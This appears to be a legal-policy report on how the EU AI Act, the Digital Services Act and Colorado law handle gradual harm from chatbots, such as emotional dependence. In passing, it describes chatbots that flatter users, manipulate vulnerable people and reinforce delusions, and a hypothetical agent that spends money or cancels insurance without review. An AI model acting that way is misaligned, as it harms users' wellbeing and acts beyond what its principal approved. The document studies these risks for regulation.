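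Under the EU Act, the provider of a high-risk system must assess it before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification", which the Act treats as creating a new system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

Ferrario gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians want a new assessment. Ferrario would compare the system's function, the standards it has to meet and how well it meets them. The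 new fairness constraints change the standards, so unless the provider had planned for them, this would be a new system.

Most chatbots are not high-risk, and even when one is, its memory is harder to fit into the legal test. The provider planned the memory feature, so it can argue that it foresaw the build-up of notes. The provider also sets the intended purpose, so that purpose stays the same even if the user now treats the chatbot as her therapist. Ferrario observes that ChatGPT has a clear technical function, generating text, but can take on social roles such as "virtual therapist". He recommends that providers document these roles and test for them before release.

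Colorado's new law has a similar gap. It defines an "intentional and substantial modification" as a "deliberate change" that materially alters a system's intended, advertised or configured use. A change that results from six months of private conversations would not normally qualify. Both laws are better suited to changes made by a company than to those that come from use.

A related problem is deciding when two systems that exist at the same time count as the same system. Ferrario finds that the EU Act has no test for this for stand-alone high-risk systems. The gap matters after an incident, when a regulator must decide whether a correction to one system should apply to others. Memory could make the problem worse, because a provider with a million users may run a million versions of a chatbot that share a model but have stored different information. If one version reinforces a user's delusion,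 the fault might affect only that account, everyone with a similar history, or every user.

Ferrario proposes combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into an overall level of trustworthiness, and reassessing the system when that level crosses a set boundary. This would avoid a new assessment after every small change. But the overall level could stay high while the chatbot's conversations with one user became steadily worse, particularly if the provider measured it on new accounts. To detect harm from extended interactions, the provider would also need to test copies with long histories.

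### The three test cases

All three test cases involve AI systems under Article 3(1). The general assistant in Case A runs on a language model, as do almost all virtual partners on sale today, including the one in Case B. Only a virtual partner with a fixed script might fall outside the definition. The agent in Case C also qualifies, and the European Commission specifically mentions agents that manage correspondence and make purchases. The definition has little to do with risk. The agent in Case C meets it in the first week, when it has learned to sort email, and still meets it later, when it spends money without review. China has no equivalent general definition for these products because its regulators define each kind of service separately.

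Modern chatbots therefore meet this definition easily, so it is not why the EU Act misses the harms they cause. Meeting it has few consequences, since the European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The narrower categories covered next, beginning with high-risk uses, determine whether anyone has to examine six months of conversations.

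## High-risk uses and consequential decisions: definitions by purpose

Apart from the separate rules for general-purpose models, the EU AI Act's risk-management duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Article 6* sets out two ways for a system to enter that category, and both depend largely on the purpose its provider gives it. Colorado has used a related test in two successive laws, based on whether a system influences an important decision about a person. Both tests work well for software that screens job applicants but poorly for a chatbot that someone talks to every evening.

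### Regulated products and listed uses

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This applies when the system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an independent check called a third-party conformity assessment. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guide *High-risk AI systems* lists toys, radio equipment and medical devices among its examples. A therapy chatbot sold as a medical device could therefore be high-risk, while the same software sold as a wellness app would normally not be.

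*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed this route. It left AI in machinery mainly to the machinery sector's own rules. It also specified that features used only for convenience or to assist the user are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The manufacturer of a doll with a built-in chatbot could argue that the chatbot is there for play and so is not a safety component. A parent could reply that the chatbot endangers a child's health if it encourages her to skip meals. The amended text does not settle whether a harmful conversation counts as a failure.

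The other route is a list of uses in *Annex III*, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count. Under essential services, for example, the list includes scoring people's credit, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance.

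Companionship is not on the list, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe as exhaustive. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding companionship would therefore probably require amending the Act.

### Exceptions for systems with a minor role

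Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk category if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares material for an assessment that comes later.

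Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for could be exempt from the high-risk category, but software that ranks the applicants could not. A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate things like their health, interests or reliability, is never exempt. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself make a system exempt.

All four exceptions are based on the assumption that a system is dangerous because it influences a decision. According to the European Commission, a provider that meets one condition needs no separate assessment of whether the system is risky, even though some risks may remain.

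The provider judges for itself whether an exception applies. It must write down its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to regulators on request. But these duties cover only systems on the list, so the provider of the virtual partner in Case B does not have to record why its product is not high-risk. A regulator who became concerned about the app would have no such assessment to request.

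### What a high-risk provider must assess

*Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when used for its intended purpose. It must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, use data collected after release to look for new risks, and act on what it finds. *Recital 65* adds risks that arise from the system's interaction with its environment.

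These duties would suit extended-interaction harms fairly well. If the virtual partner in Case B were high-risk, its provider would have to consider its users' health and monitor for problems after launch. But the 2026 regulation describes the risks in more technical terms, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. These are only examples, but a provider that checked for nothing else could easily overlook emotional dependence.

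No provider has to do any of this yet. The duties were to begin in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

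Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Popular chatbots change often, so they may soon lose this exemption, although stored conversations alone might not count as a design change.

### How the provider sets the intended purpose

The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for a system, including its context and conditions. Evidence of that purpose comes from the provider's instructions, advertising, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider has to classify the system before release, when nobody yet knows how people will use it.

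The definition excludes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act treats separately. Suppose a provider sells an assistant only for writing and research, and an employer uses it to rank job applicants. Under the basic definition, the employer's use does not make the assistant high-risk for the original provider. The employer may instead become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties that follow. This works reasonably well when a business changes the purpose. If an individual uses the same assistant for therapy, nobody takes on those duties, because such therapy is not a listed use.

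Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines would make it harder for providers of general assistants to stay out of the high-risk category. It applies to systems presented as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". The European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of such a system's purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable, unless the provider consistently limits the system's use or excludes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising promoted them.

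DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It notes that many providers promote their assistants for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* calls the paragraph "a very significant expansion" that could reach chatbots and AI agents.

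Paragraph 12 is easy to justify for a company that advertises its assistant to recruiters, but harder for one that only invites people to "ask anything", because it then comes close to treating a foreseeable use as an intended one. The Commission could answer that a company that markets a product for everything has chosen a very broad purpose. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Like its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, they are not binding.

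### Whether paragraph 12 helps with companionship

Paragraph 12 would do little directly about companionship, because it extends a system's purpose to the uses in Annex III, which do not include companionship. A provider could exclude every listed use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from all its documents while millions of people continued to use the assistant for emotional support.

If a provider did not exclude those uses, its assistant would be high-risk, which might help indirectly. Article 9 refers to the risks that "the high-risk AI system" can pose when used for its intended purpose, which for a general assistant includes ordinary conversation. On this reading, the provider in Case A would have to examine emotional dependence because its product can also screen job applicants. The provider would probably argue that its duties extend only to the listed uses. The draft does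 not resolve this because it covers only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties.

Even under the more generous reading, a general assistant that some people use for companionship might need a full risk assessment, while an app sold to teenagers as a virtual partner would not, because its provider markets it only for one purpose, which is not listed.

Annex III includes emotion recognition under biometrics, which could cover some companion apps. According to Hogan Lovells, the Commission's draft counts facial expressions, gestures and raised voices as possible signs of emotion. A virtual partner designed to infer sadness from a user's voice might therefore be high-risk, while one that infers it from typed messages probably would not be, even though the user might become just as attached to it.

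### Colorado's move from risk assessments to notices

Colorado's 2024 act resembled the EU's approach but focused on discrimination. It covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions and required businesses that used them ("deployers") to carry out impact assessments. SB 26-189 replaced that act before those duties took effect. The new law applies to "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services.

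| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the decision | A substantial factor | More than a minor factor, and it affects the outcome |
| Deployer's risk duties | Risk management and impact assessments | No express duty |
| Rights after an unfavourable decision | Ways to challenge it | An explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
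| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Required | No longer required |
| Start date | June 2026, but replaced first | January 2027 |

Law firms disagree about whether Colorado's new AI law is narrower than the one it replaced. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* emphasises the duties that Colorado removed. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* notes that the new law lowers the threshold for how much an AI system must influence a decision and no longer exempts banks. Both are accurate, because the law can cover more decisions while requiring less of companies.

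Goodwin also expects some companies to keep testing their systems voluntarily. If a system contributes to unlawful discrimination, the developer and the deployer share liability according to fault, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. Both therefore have a reason to keep evidence that they took care. But this is a reason to test for discrimination, which is also what the 2024 act would have required companies to assess, so repealing those assessments made little difference to the chance that anyone would examine emotional dependence.

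Both laws can exempt general-purpose chatbots through the exceptions described earlier. A provider can forbid landlords and employers from relying on its chatbot and still offer unlimited emotional conversation. The 2024 act would at least have required a notice telling users they were dealing with AI. Colorado now has a separate law for chatbots.

The start date may also change. Before Colorado replaced the 2024 act, the AI company xAI sued to block it. A federal court then ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce that act, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in May 2026 that an injunction could delay the new law.

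### Harm without a decision

When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person can ask for the reasons, correct an error in the data and request a human review. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, uses a similar example to explain why Europe needs AI rules: people may not be able to find out why a system disadvantaged them when they applied for a job or a public benefit.

In Case A, nobody makes a decision of this kind. If the user stops seeing friends, that is the user's own choice, even if months of conversation influenced it, so there is no refusal that someone must explain or a reviewer could reverse. Colorado's law applies only when there is a consequential decision, and most of the EU's listed uses involve an institution judging or sorting people.

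Exceptions on the EU list include AI that helps keep critical infrastructure safe and systems intended to influence elections or referendums. The election entry shows that legislators can regulate influence on people's own choices. But it depends on the provider's intention, and providers of companion apps do not usually intend to make their users lonelier.

The 2026 regulation took a different approach when it added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a system built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Investigators can reproduce a forbidden image in minutes. A similar rule for emotional dependence would be harder to apply because the dependence may develop over six months of a user's life, which no one can reproduce.

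### The case for a narrow list

A narrow list lets companies check before launch whether their product is on it, and most then have no high-risk duties. A broad category such as "systems that may affect mental health" could cover games, dating apps and news feeds, and each company would have to guess whether it was included. Paragraph 12 makes the answer less certain for general assistants, because it would depend on everything the provider publishes about them.

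The burden of compliance is another reason. The EU delayed its own rules partly because this burden was proving heavier than expected. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the 2024 act but warned that it created a "complex compliance regime". Unnecessary assessments also take up regulators' time.

A short list also lets regulators focus on people who have little chance to protect themselves. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications and cannot easily avoid it, whereas a chatbot user knows about the chatbot and can stop using it. This argument is weaker for someone who has become dependent on the chatbot, and weaker still for a 15-year-old.

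These are good reasons to keep the list short, but they do not explain why it omits companionship. The omission may be partly because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Lawmakers could add a narrowly worded entry for companion apps and keep most of the certainty that a list provides.

### The three test cases

| Case | EU high-risk rules | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
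|---|---|---|
| A: general assistant | Possibly covered under paragraph 12, because of its other uses | Outside if it meets the chatbot exclusion |
| B: virtual partner | Outside, unless it is a regulated product or intended to recognise emotions from biometric data | Outside, because it makes no consequential decision |
| C: personal agent | Possibly covered under paragraph 12 | Probably outside, but some actions could fall within it |

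The 2024 Colorado act would probably have left out all three, because none of them is meant to play a substantial part in a consequential decision.

Case C is the hardest to classify because the agent makes decisions. The European Commission would treat linked AI components as a single system if together they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, so a company could not avoid the rules by dividing a recruitment tool among several agents. But answering someone's email and paying their bills are not listed. Annex III covers software that a lender uses to judge a borrower, but the agent in Case C works for the borrower.

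Colorado's definition is less clear. It includes an "action about a consumer" that relates to the consumer's access to insurance or lending. If the agent cancelled the user's health insurance to save money, a lawyer could argue that this was such an action, and the chatbot exclusion might not apply because the agent did more than provide information. But the law's notices and reviews seem designed for a business that makes decisions about its customers or applicants. Even if the argument succeeded, the company's main duties to the user would be notices and a review of the cancellation, and it would not have to examine how the user came to stop checking the agent's decisions.

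## EU rules on manipulation, disclosure and online platforms

A chatbot that is not high-risk is still subject to other EU rules. The AI Act bans some forms of manipulation and requires companies to disclose that their chatbots are AI. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose, including to mental well-being. Only the DSA requires a company to look for gradual psychological harm before anyone complains, and it covers very few chatbots.

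### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two of the bans could apply to a companion app or a general assistant. A regulator must show that every condition of a ban is met and that there is a plausible causal link between the conditions.

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
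|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leading to a decision they would not otherwise have made | Materially distorts it |
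| Harm | Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely | The same |

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain these conditions. Subliminal techniques influence people without their noticing, for example through images that flash by too quickly to see. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, often by exploiting a bias or an emotional weakness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

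The EU rules on manipulation do not require intent. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewards them. Chatbots may have learned to flatter users in the same way, so sycophancy could in principle count as manipulation. However, the Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. It is similarly lenient about invented facts if users are properly warned, the system has safeguards and it is not deployed in a sensitive area such as health.

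Unlike the high-risk category, these bans do not depend on a system's intended purpose. The Commission points out that a provider that wants to manipulate its users will rarely say so in its instructions or advertising.

The effect on behaviour has to be substantial, and ordinary persuasion remains lawful. Regulators would normally assess the effect on an average member of the affected group, a test borrowed from EU consumer law. They can assess the effect on a specific person instead if the manipulation is highly personal, as it might be in a chatbot that remembers each user.

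One of the Commission's examples, similar to the meal planner described earlier, is a well-being chatbot that exploits its users' vulnerabilities and leads some of them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water. If serious illness is likely to result and the provider has not taken appropriate precautions, the ban applies even though the provider meant no harm. The ban concerns the system's effect, so the meal planner's provider could not defend itself merely by showing that each reply was harmless.

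### Companion chatbots and harm that accumulates

The Commission's guidelines address harm from extended interaction more clearly than the EU rules on high-risk systems do. The Commission counts psychological harm as a type of significant harm and states that it "may accumulate over time and may not be immediately apparent". A regulator deciding whether harm is significant should consider cumulative effects, how long the harm lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the victims are. Even short-lived effects can count if they occur often. EU consumer law has no comparable threshold of significant harm.

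Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. The first app imitates human speech and emotion to influence its users, who become dependent on it, and this may lead to serious harm such as suicidal behaviour. The Commission uses it to illustrate the kind of psychological harm that the ban covers. The second app has a human-like design and responds to emotions, which makes people use it more, but the ban does not cover it because it does nothing else manipulative that is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

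The two apps could have nearly the same features. They differ mainly in what happens to their users, so a provider that never measures dependence cannot know which example its own app resembles.

Article 5(1)(b) is easier to apply to children because it does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission treats everyone under 18 as a child and recommends a precautionary approach when the risk is uncertain. It warns that a system that simulates human emotions can exploit children's vulnerabilities by encouraging unhealthy attachment and prolonging use, but it distinguishes such designs from legitimate efforts to keep users engaged.

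Lonely adults do not have this protection. The Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness is not a "specific" social or economic situation. A regulator could still use Article 5(1)(a) against a company that exploits loneliness, but would have to prove a manipulative technique and an impaired decision.

### No duty to look for the harm

Article 5 forbids harmful manipulation but does not require providers to test for dependence, record what they find or report it. The Commission only "encourages" providers that use manipulative techniques to be transparent, give users control and follow good industry practice. The Act's separate rules for the most advanced models also address harmful manipulation, but at the level of the model.

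The large fines give companies some reason to test voluntarily. But a company that finds a problem also creates evidence that it could have foreseen the harm, which is one factor regulators consider. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against a study that nobody requires, even though ignorance is not a complete defence. The Commission considers what the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

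Regulators can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may not want to complain about it, and relatives may not know what messages it has sent.

The Commission reviewed the Act's bans and its list of high-risk uses in May 2026. Nobody had reported a breach of the bans in Article 5, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese government. This is weak evidence that companies were complying, because the summary states that the enforcement rules did not yet apply. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates enforcement by national authorities from August 2025.

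The Commission also concluded in its review that it needed more evidence on self-help and emotional support chatbots, and it put them on a list to monitor. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, considers this the most revealing part of the review because therapy chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe and remain outside the high-risk category. The Commission's caution is understandable because the research is limited. However, providers are best placed to collect the evidence it is waiting for, and Article 5 does not require them to produce it.

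*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that the AI Act explicitly recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation, without requiring physical harm. The Commission already interprets the Act this way in its guidelines, so the main benefit would be to make that interpretation binding. The bans that legislators added to Article 5 in 2026 concern imagery instead, and apply from 2 December 2026, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

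### The duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI

Article 50(1) applies to far more chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The duty covers both older and new products. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for smaller companies).

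Providers do not need to give notice when it is obvious that users are interacting with AI, but the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. A coding assistant available only to professional developers may qualify. A chatbot open to the general public usually will not, because its users include children and others who may not realise it is AI. A line in the terms of service is not sufficient notice, and neither is calling the product an "assistant".

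People must receive the information no later than their first interaction. The Commission's guidance on later notices is not entirely consistent. In one paragraph, the Commission considers a single prominent notice before the first interaction sufficient in most cases. In another, it expects at least one notice at the start of each session. Someone who opens an app every evening could therefore receive one notice under the first paragraph but hundreds under the second.

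The Commission says periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" for children, for AI companions that may create emotional dependence, and for long conversations in which users may be distressed or at risk of addiction-like behaviour. Some US and Chinese laws also require repeated reminders. A chatbot must also disclose what it is when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about it. In Case A, the provider's system would have to correct the user's belief that the assistant was secretly human, but Article 50 would not require it to correct a false belief about the user's neighbours.

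AI agents have to tell the people they contact that they are AI and identify the person they act for. At key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation, they should also remind the person who instructs them that they are AI.

The main objection to these notices is that most people who become attached to a chatbot already know it is software, as some of ELIZA's users did. If the user in Case A received a notice every day for six months, about 180 notices would repeat what the user knew on the first day. The Act's preamble gives avoiding overreliance as one aim of the notice, but people can know that a chatbot is artificial without knowing whether they rely on it too much.

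Reminders might still help by interrupting a long conversation. They could also become so familiar that users ignore them, a problem the Commission calls "banner blindness". In its guidelines on Article 5, the Commission accepts that chatbots may sometimes distort people's behaviour significantly despite a notice.

### Risk assessments for very large online services

The DSA requires a "very large" online platform or search engine to assess the systemic risks of its service, including negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being. The company must then reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the company must repeat the assessment every year and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

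The duty depends on size because the law targets services that reach enough people to affect society as a whole. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A size threshold makes sense for rare harms. If a service with 159 million users made one in a thousand of them dependent, it would affect 159,000 people. But a companion app with a million users could harm one in twenty of them, or 50,000 people, without having to carry out this assessment.

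The DSA's rules for very large services apply only to online platforms and search engines. An online platform spreads its users' content to the public, while a search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites". A chatbot that writes private replies does not clearly fit either definition. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid, since it finds information on request but also has platform features such as custom applications and persistent conversations.

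On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI assistant to receive this designation, and its provider has until January 2027 to comply. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026) concludes that classification depends on what a service does, whatever its provider calls it, and expects providers of other assistants with web search to pay attention to the decision.

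A chatbot could also come under these rules as part of another service. Before the designation, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reported a Commission source as saying that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot like Grok, which is built into a social network.

### Whether the designation covers ordinary conversation

OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function. Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, including most of those in which someone talks about a divorce or a bad day at work. It is unclear whether OpenAI has to assess the risks of these conversations.

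Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, find that the designation decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. If ChatGPT were treated the same way, ordinary chat could remain outside the designation. But the DSA also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one.

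Their argument is persuasive because Snapchat's messages pass between people, whereas ChatGPT answers in the same conversation whether or not it searches the web. A user might ask about insomnia, receive an answer with links, and then spend an hour discussing the worries that cause it. An assessment that covered only the answer with links would miss the discussion that followed, which is the part most likely to create dependence. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have settled the question.

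Even a broad assessment could miss gradual harm if OpenAI tested only single replies. Outside researchers might help detect it, because the DSA lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers can use only publicly accessible data, which excludes private conversations. OpenAI must also include its advertising system in the assessment. The company began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe shortly before the designation, and advertising income gives a company another reason to keep people using its product longer.

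### Cases A and B

The virtual partner in Case B is the more likely of the two to break Article 5. Its user is 15, and the Commission's warning about simulated emotion and children describes this kind of product. If the app also uses dark patterns like those Rauh and colleagues found in five companion apps, a regulator would have good evidence of exploitation. The regulator would still have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely, and there is little research on teenagers who use such apps for months. A documented decline in the user's sleep, schoolwork or friendships would help show this, especially if other users had similar problems.

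In Case A, a regulator would have to show that the assistant's repeated agreement was a manipulative or deceptive technique. The provider could reply that the agreement was incidental, and point to its warnings and safeguards. It could also argue that the user's problems had other causes, since the Commission excludes harm from outside factors that a provider could not reasonably foresee. Article 5 would probably apply only if the provider knew or should have known that its assistant reinforced delusions, and the provider did too little about it.

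Both providers must tell users they are dealing with AI. Case B would probably require periodic reminders in language suitable for a teenager. Case A might require periodic reminders once the conversations became emotional.

Under the DSA, the outcome for Case A depends on which assistant the person uses. If it is ChatGPT, OpenAI will have to assess risks to mental well-being from January 2027, at least for search. Providers have no such duty for assistants that are neither designated by the Commission nor part of a designated service. The app in Case B is probably too small to be designated, and may not be a platform or search engine. If it lets users publish their own characters, it could count as an online platform and have to protect minors, but its provider would not have to assess systemic risks unless it reached 45 million users.

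## General-purpose and frontier models: definitions by computing power and capability

The EU AI Act also regulates the models inside chatbots, separately from the chatbots themselves. Developers of the most advanced models have to assess "systemic" risks before and after release. California and New York have similar laws for the most capable models, which they call "frontier" models. These duties do not depend on the use a provider advertises, so a general assistant outside the high-risk category may still contain a model that its developer has to assess. But the assessment focuses on disasters such as a biological attack.

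### The model and the product built on it

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, according to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

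The start-up behind the virtual partner in Case B might pay a large AI company for access to its model. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects. The same is true of a companion app. The AI company is responsible for the model, and the start-up is responsible for the app.

Before release, the AI company can test whether its model contains the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent, because that knowledge will be present in every product built on the model, but it cannot test how a 15-year-old will feel about a character that the start-up has not written yet. Much of what sustains the teenager's relationship with the character is outside the model, such as the stored memories and the pop-ups that Rauh and colleagues found in companion apps. Legal duties that apply to the model therefore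 tend to produce tests of capabilities. Some of the risk in these relationships can still come from the model, because its training can produce a tendency to flatter users that every product built on it may inherit.

The start-up could also retrain the model to be more affectionate without taking on a model provider's duties. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the modification has to use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training, which is far more than it takes to make a model more affectionate.

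### Computing thresholds in the EU

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the provider sells it. It must also be suitable for use in many other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

This wording sets no measurable threshold, so the Commission added an indicator. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large dataset takes roughly that many operations. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the definition if it is too narrow, and a model below it can qualify if it is versatile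 enough.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. None of this requires them to study how a model affects its users. The duty to assess risks applies only to models "with systemic risk".

A model enters that category under Article 51 if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models. Providers can estimate the figure before training starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold. A provider can contest the classification with evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It generally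 cannot rely on its safety measures, because these reduce a risk that the model still poses.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered users. A model with modest capabilities and a very large number of users could therefore qualify in principle.

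The computing threshold is becoming a less accurate way to identify the "most advanced" models. In 2025 independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's chapter on systemic risk and a statement by the chairs who led the drafting. The chairs assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Each new model also raises the standard for "most advanced", which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* calls a "moving target problem" because an older model can lose its classification while just as many people use it in the same way.

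The duties have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market then. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large training run as a single model, so a release with a new name may still qualify for the later deadline.

### Article 3(65), clause by clause

The Act defines systemic risk separately from the test for classifying models. Each part of the definition raises a different question about emotional dependence.

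| Words in Article 3(65) | What they require | Does emotional dependence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | A link to what the most advanced models can do | Doubtful, since people also became attached to ELIZA |
| "significant impact on the Union market" | An economic effect, or a broader effect on a market that the law also shapes to protect rights | Doubtful if only economic effects count |
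| "due to their reach" or to negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Wide use, or serious effects that have occurred or are reasonably foreseeable | Probably, if enough users are affected |
| "propagated at scale across the value chain" | A risk that can pass from the model into many products | Partly: a tendency to flatter can spread this way, but an app's pop-ups cannot |

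The word "specific" causes the most difficulty, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* considers three ways to read it. If a type of risk had to be unique to the most advanced models, hardly anything would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the risk only had to involve an ability that advanced models share with other models, such as writing text, many everyday harms would qualify. The paper would prefer a broad definition but concludes that an intermediate reading fits the Act best, under which a risk is systemic if the most advanced models make it significantly more likely or more severe.

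If a cheap model and a frontier model each made 2% of their users dependent, the dependence would not be specific to advanced capabilities. Oddly, it would therefore not count as a systemic risk, even if it affected millions of people.

The paper also argues for a broad reading of "Union market". Discrimination or false information can do serious damage without a clear economic effect, and the Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as trade. The same argument would help to include emotional dependence among the risks covered, since it may lead a user to lose friendships but cause little financial loss.

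### What the Code of Practice tells providers to look for

Providers that follow the Code must always assess four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use them, or makes an attack much more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
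- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks. They start by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include "public mental health". Providers then consider each risk's nature and sources, which can include the model's ability to manipulate people and its number of users, and decide which risks are systemic.

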